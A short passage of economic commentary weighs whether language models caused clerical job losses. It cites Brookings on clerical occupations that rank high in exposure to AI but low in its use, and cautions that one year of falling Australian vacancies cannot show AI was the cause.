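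Brookings also notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure to AI but low on current use of it. If clerks and their employers have used language models less than programmers have, the models are less likely to have caused most of the clerical losses so far. The fall in Australian vacancies may be an early sign that this is changing, but one year of decline is not enough to tell whether AI was the cause or employers were continuing their older practice of not replacing clerks who leave.
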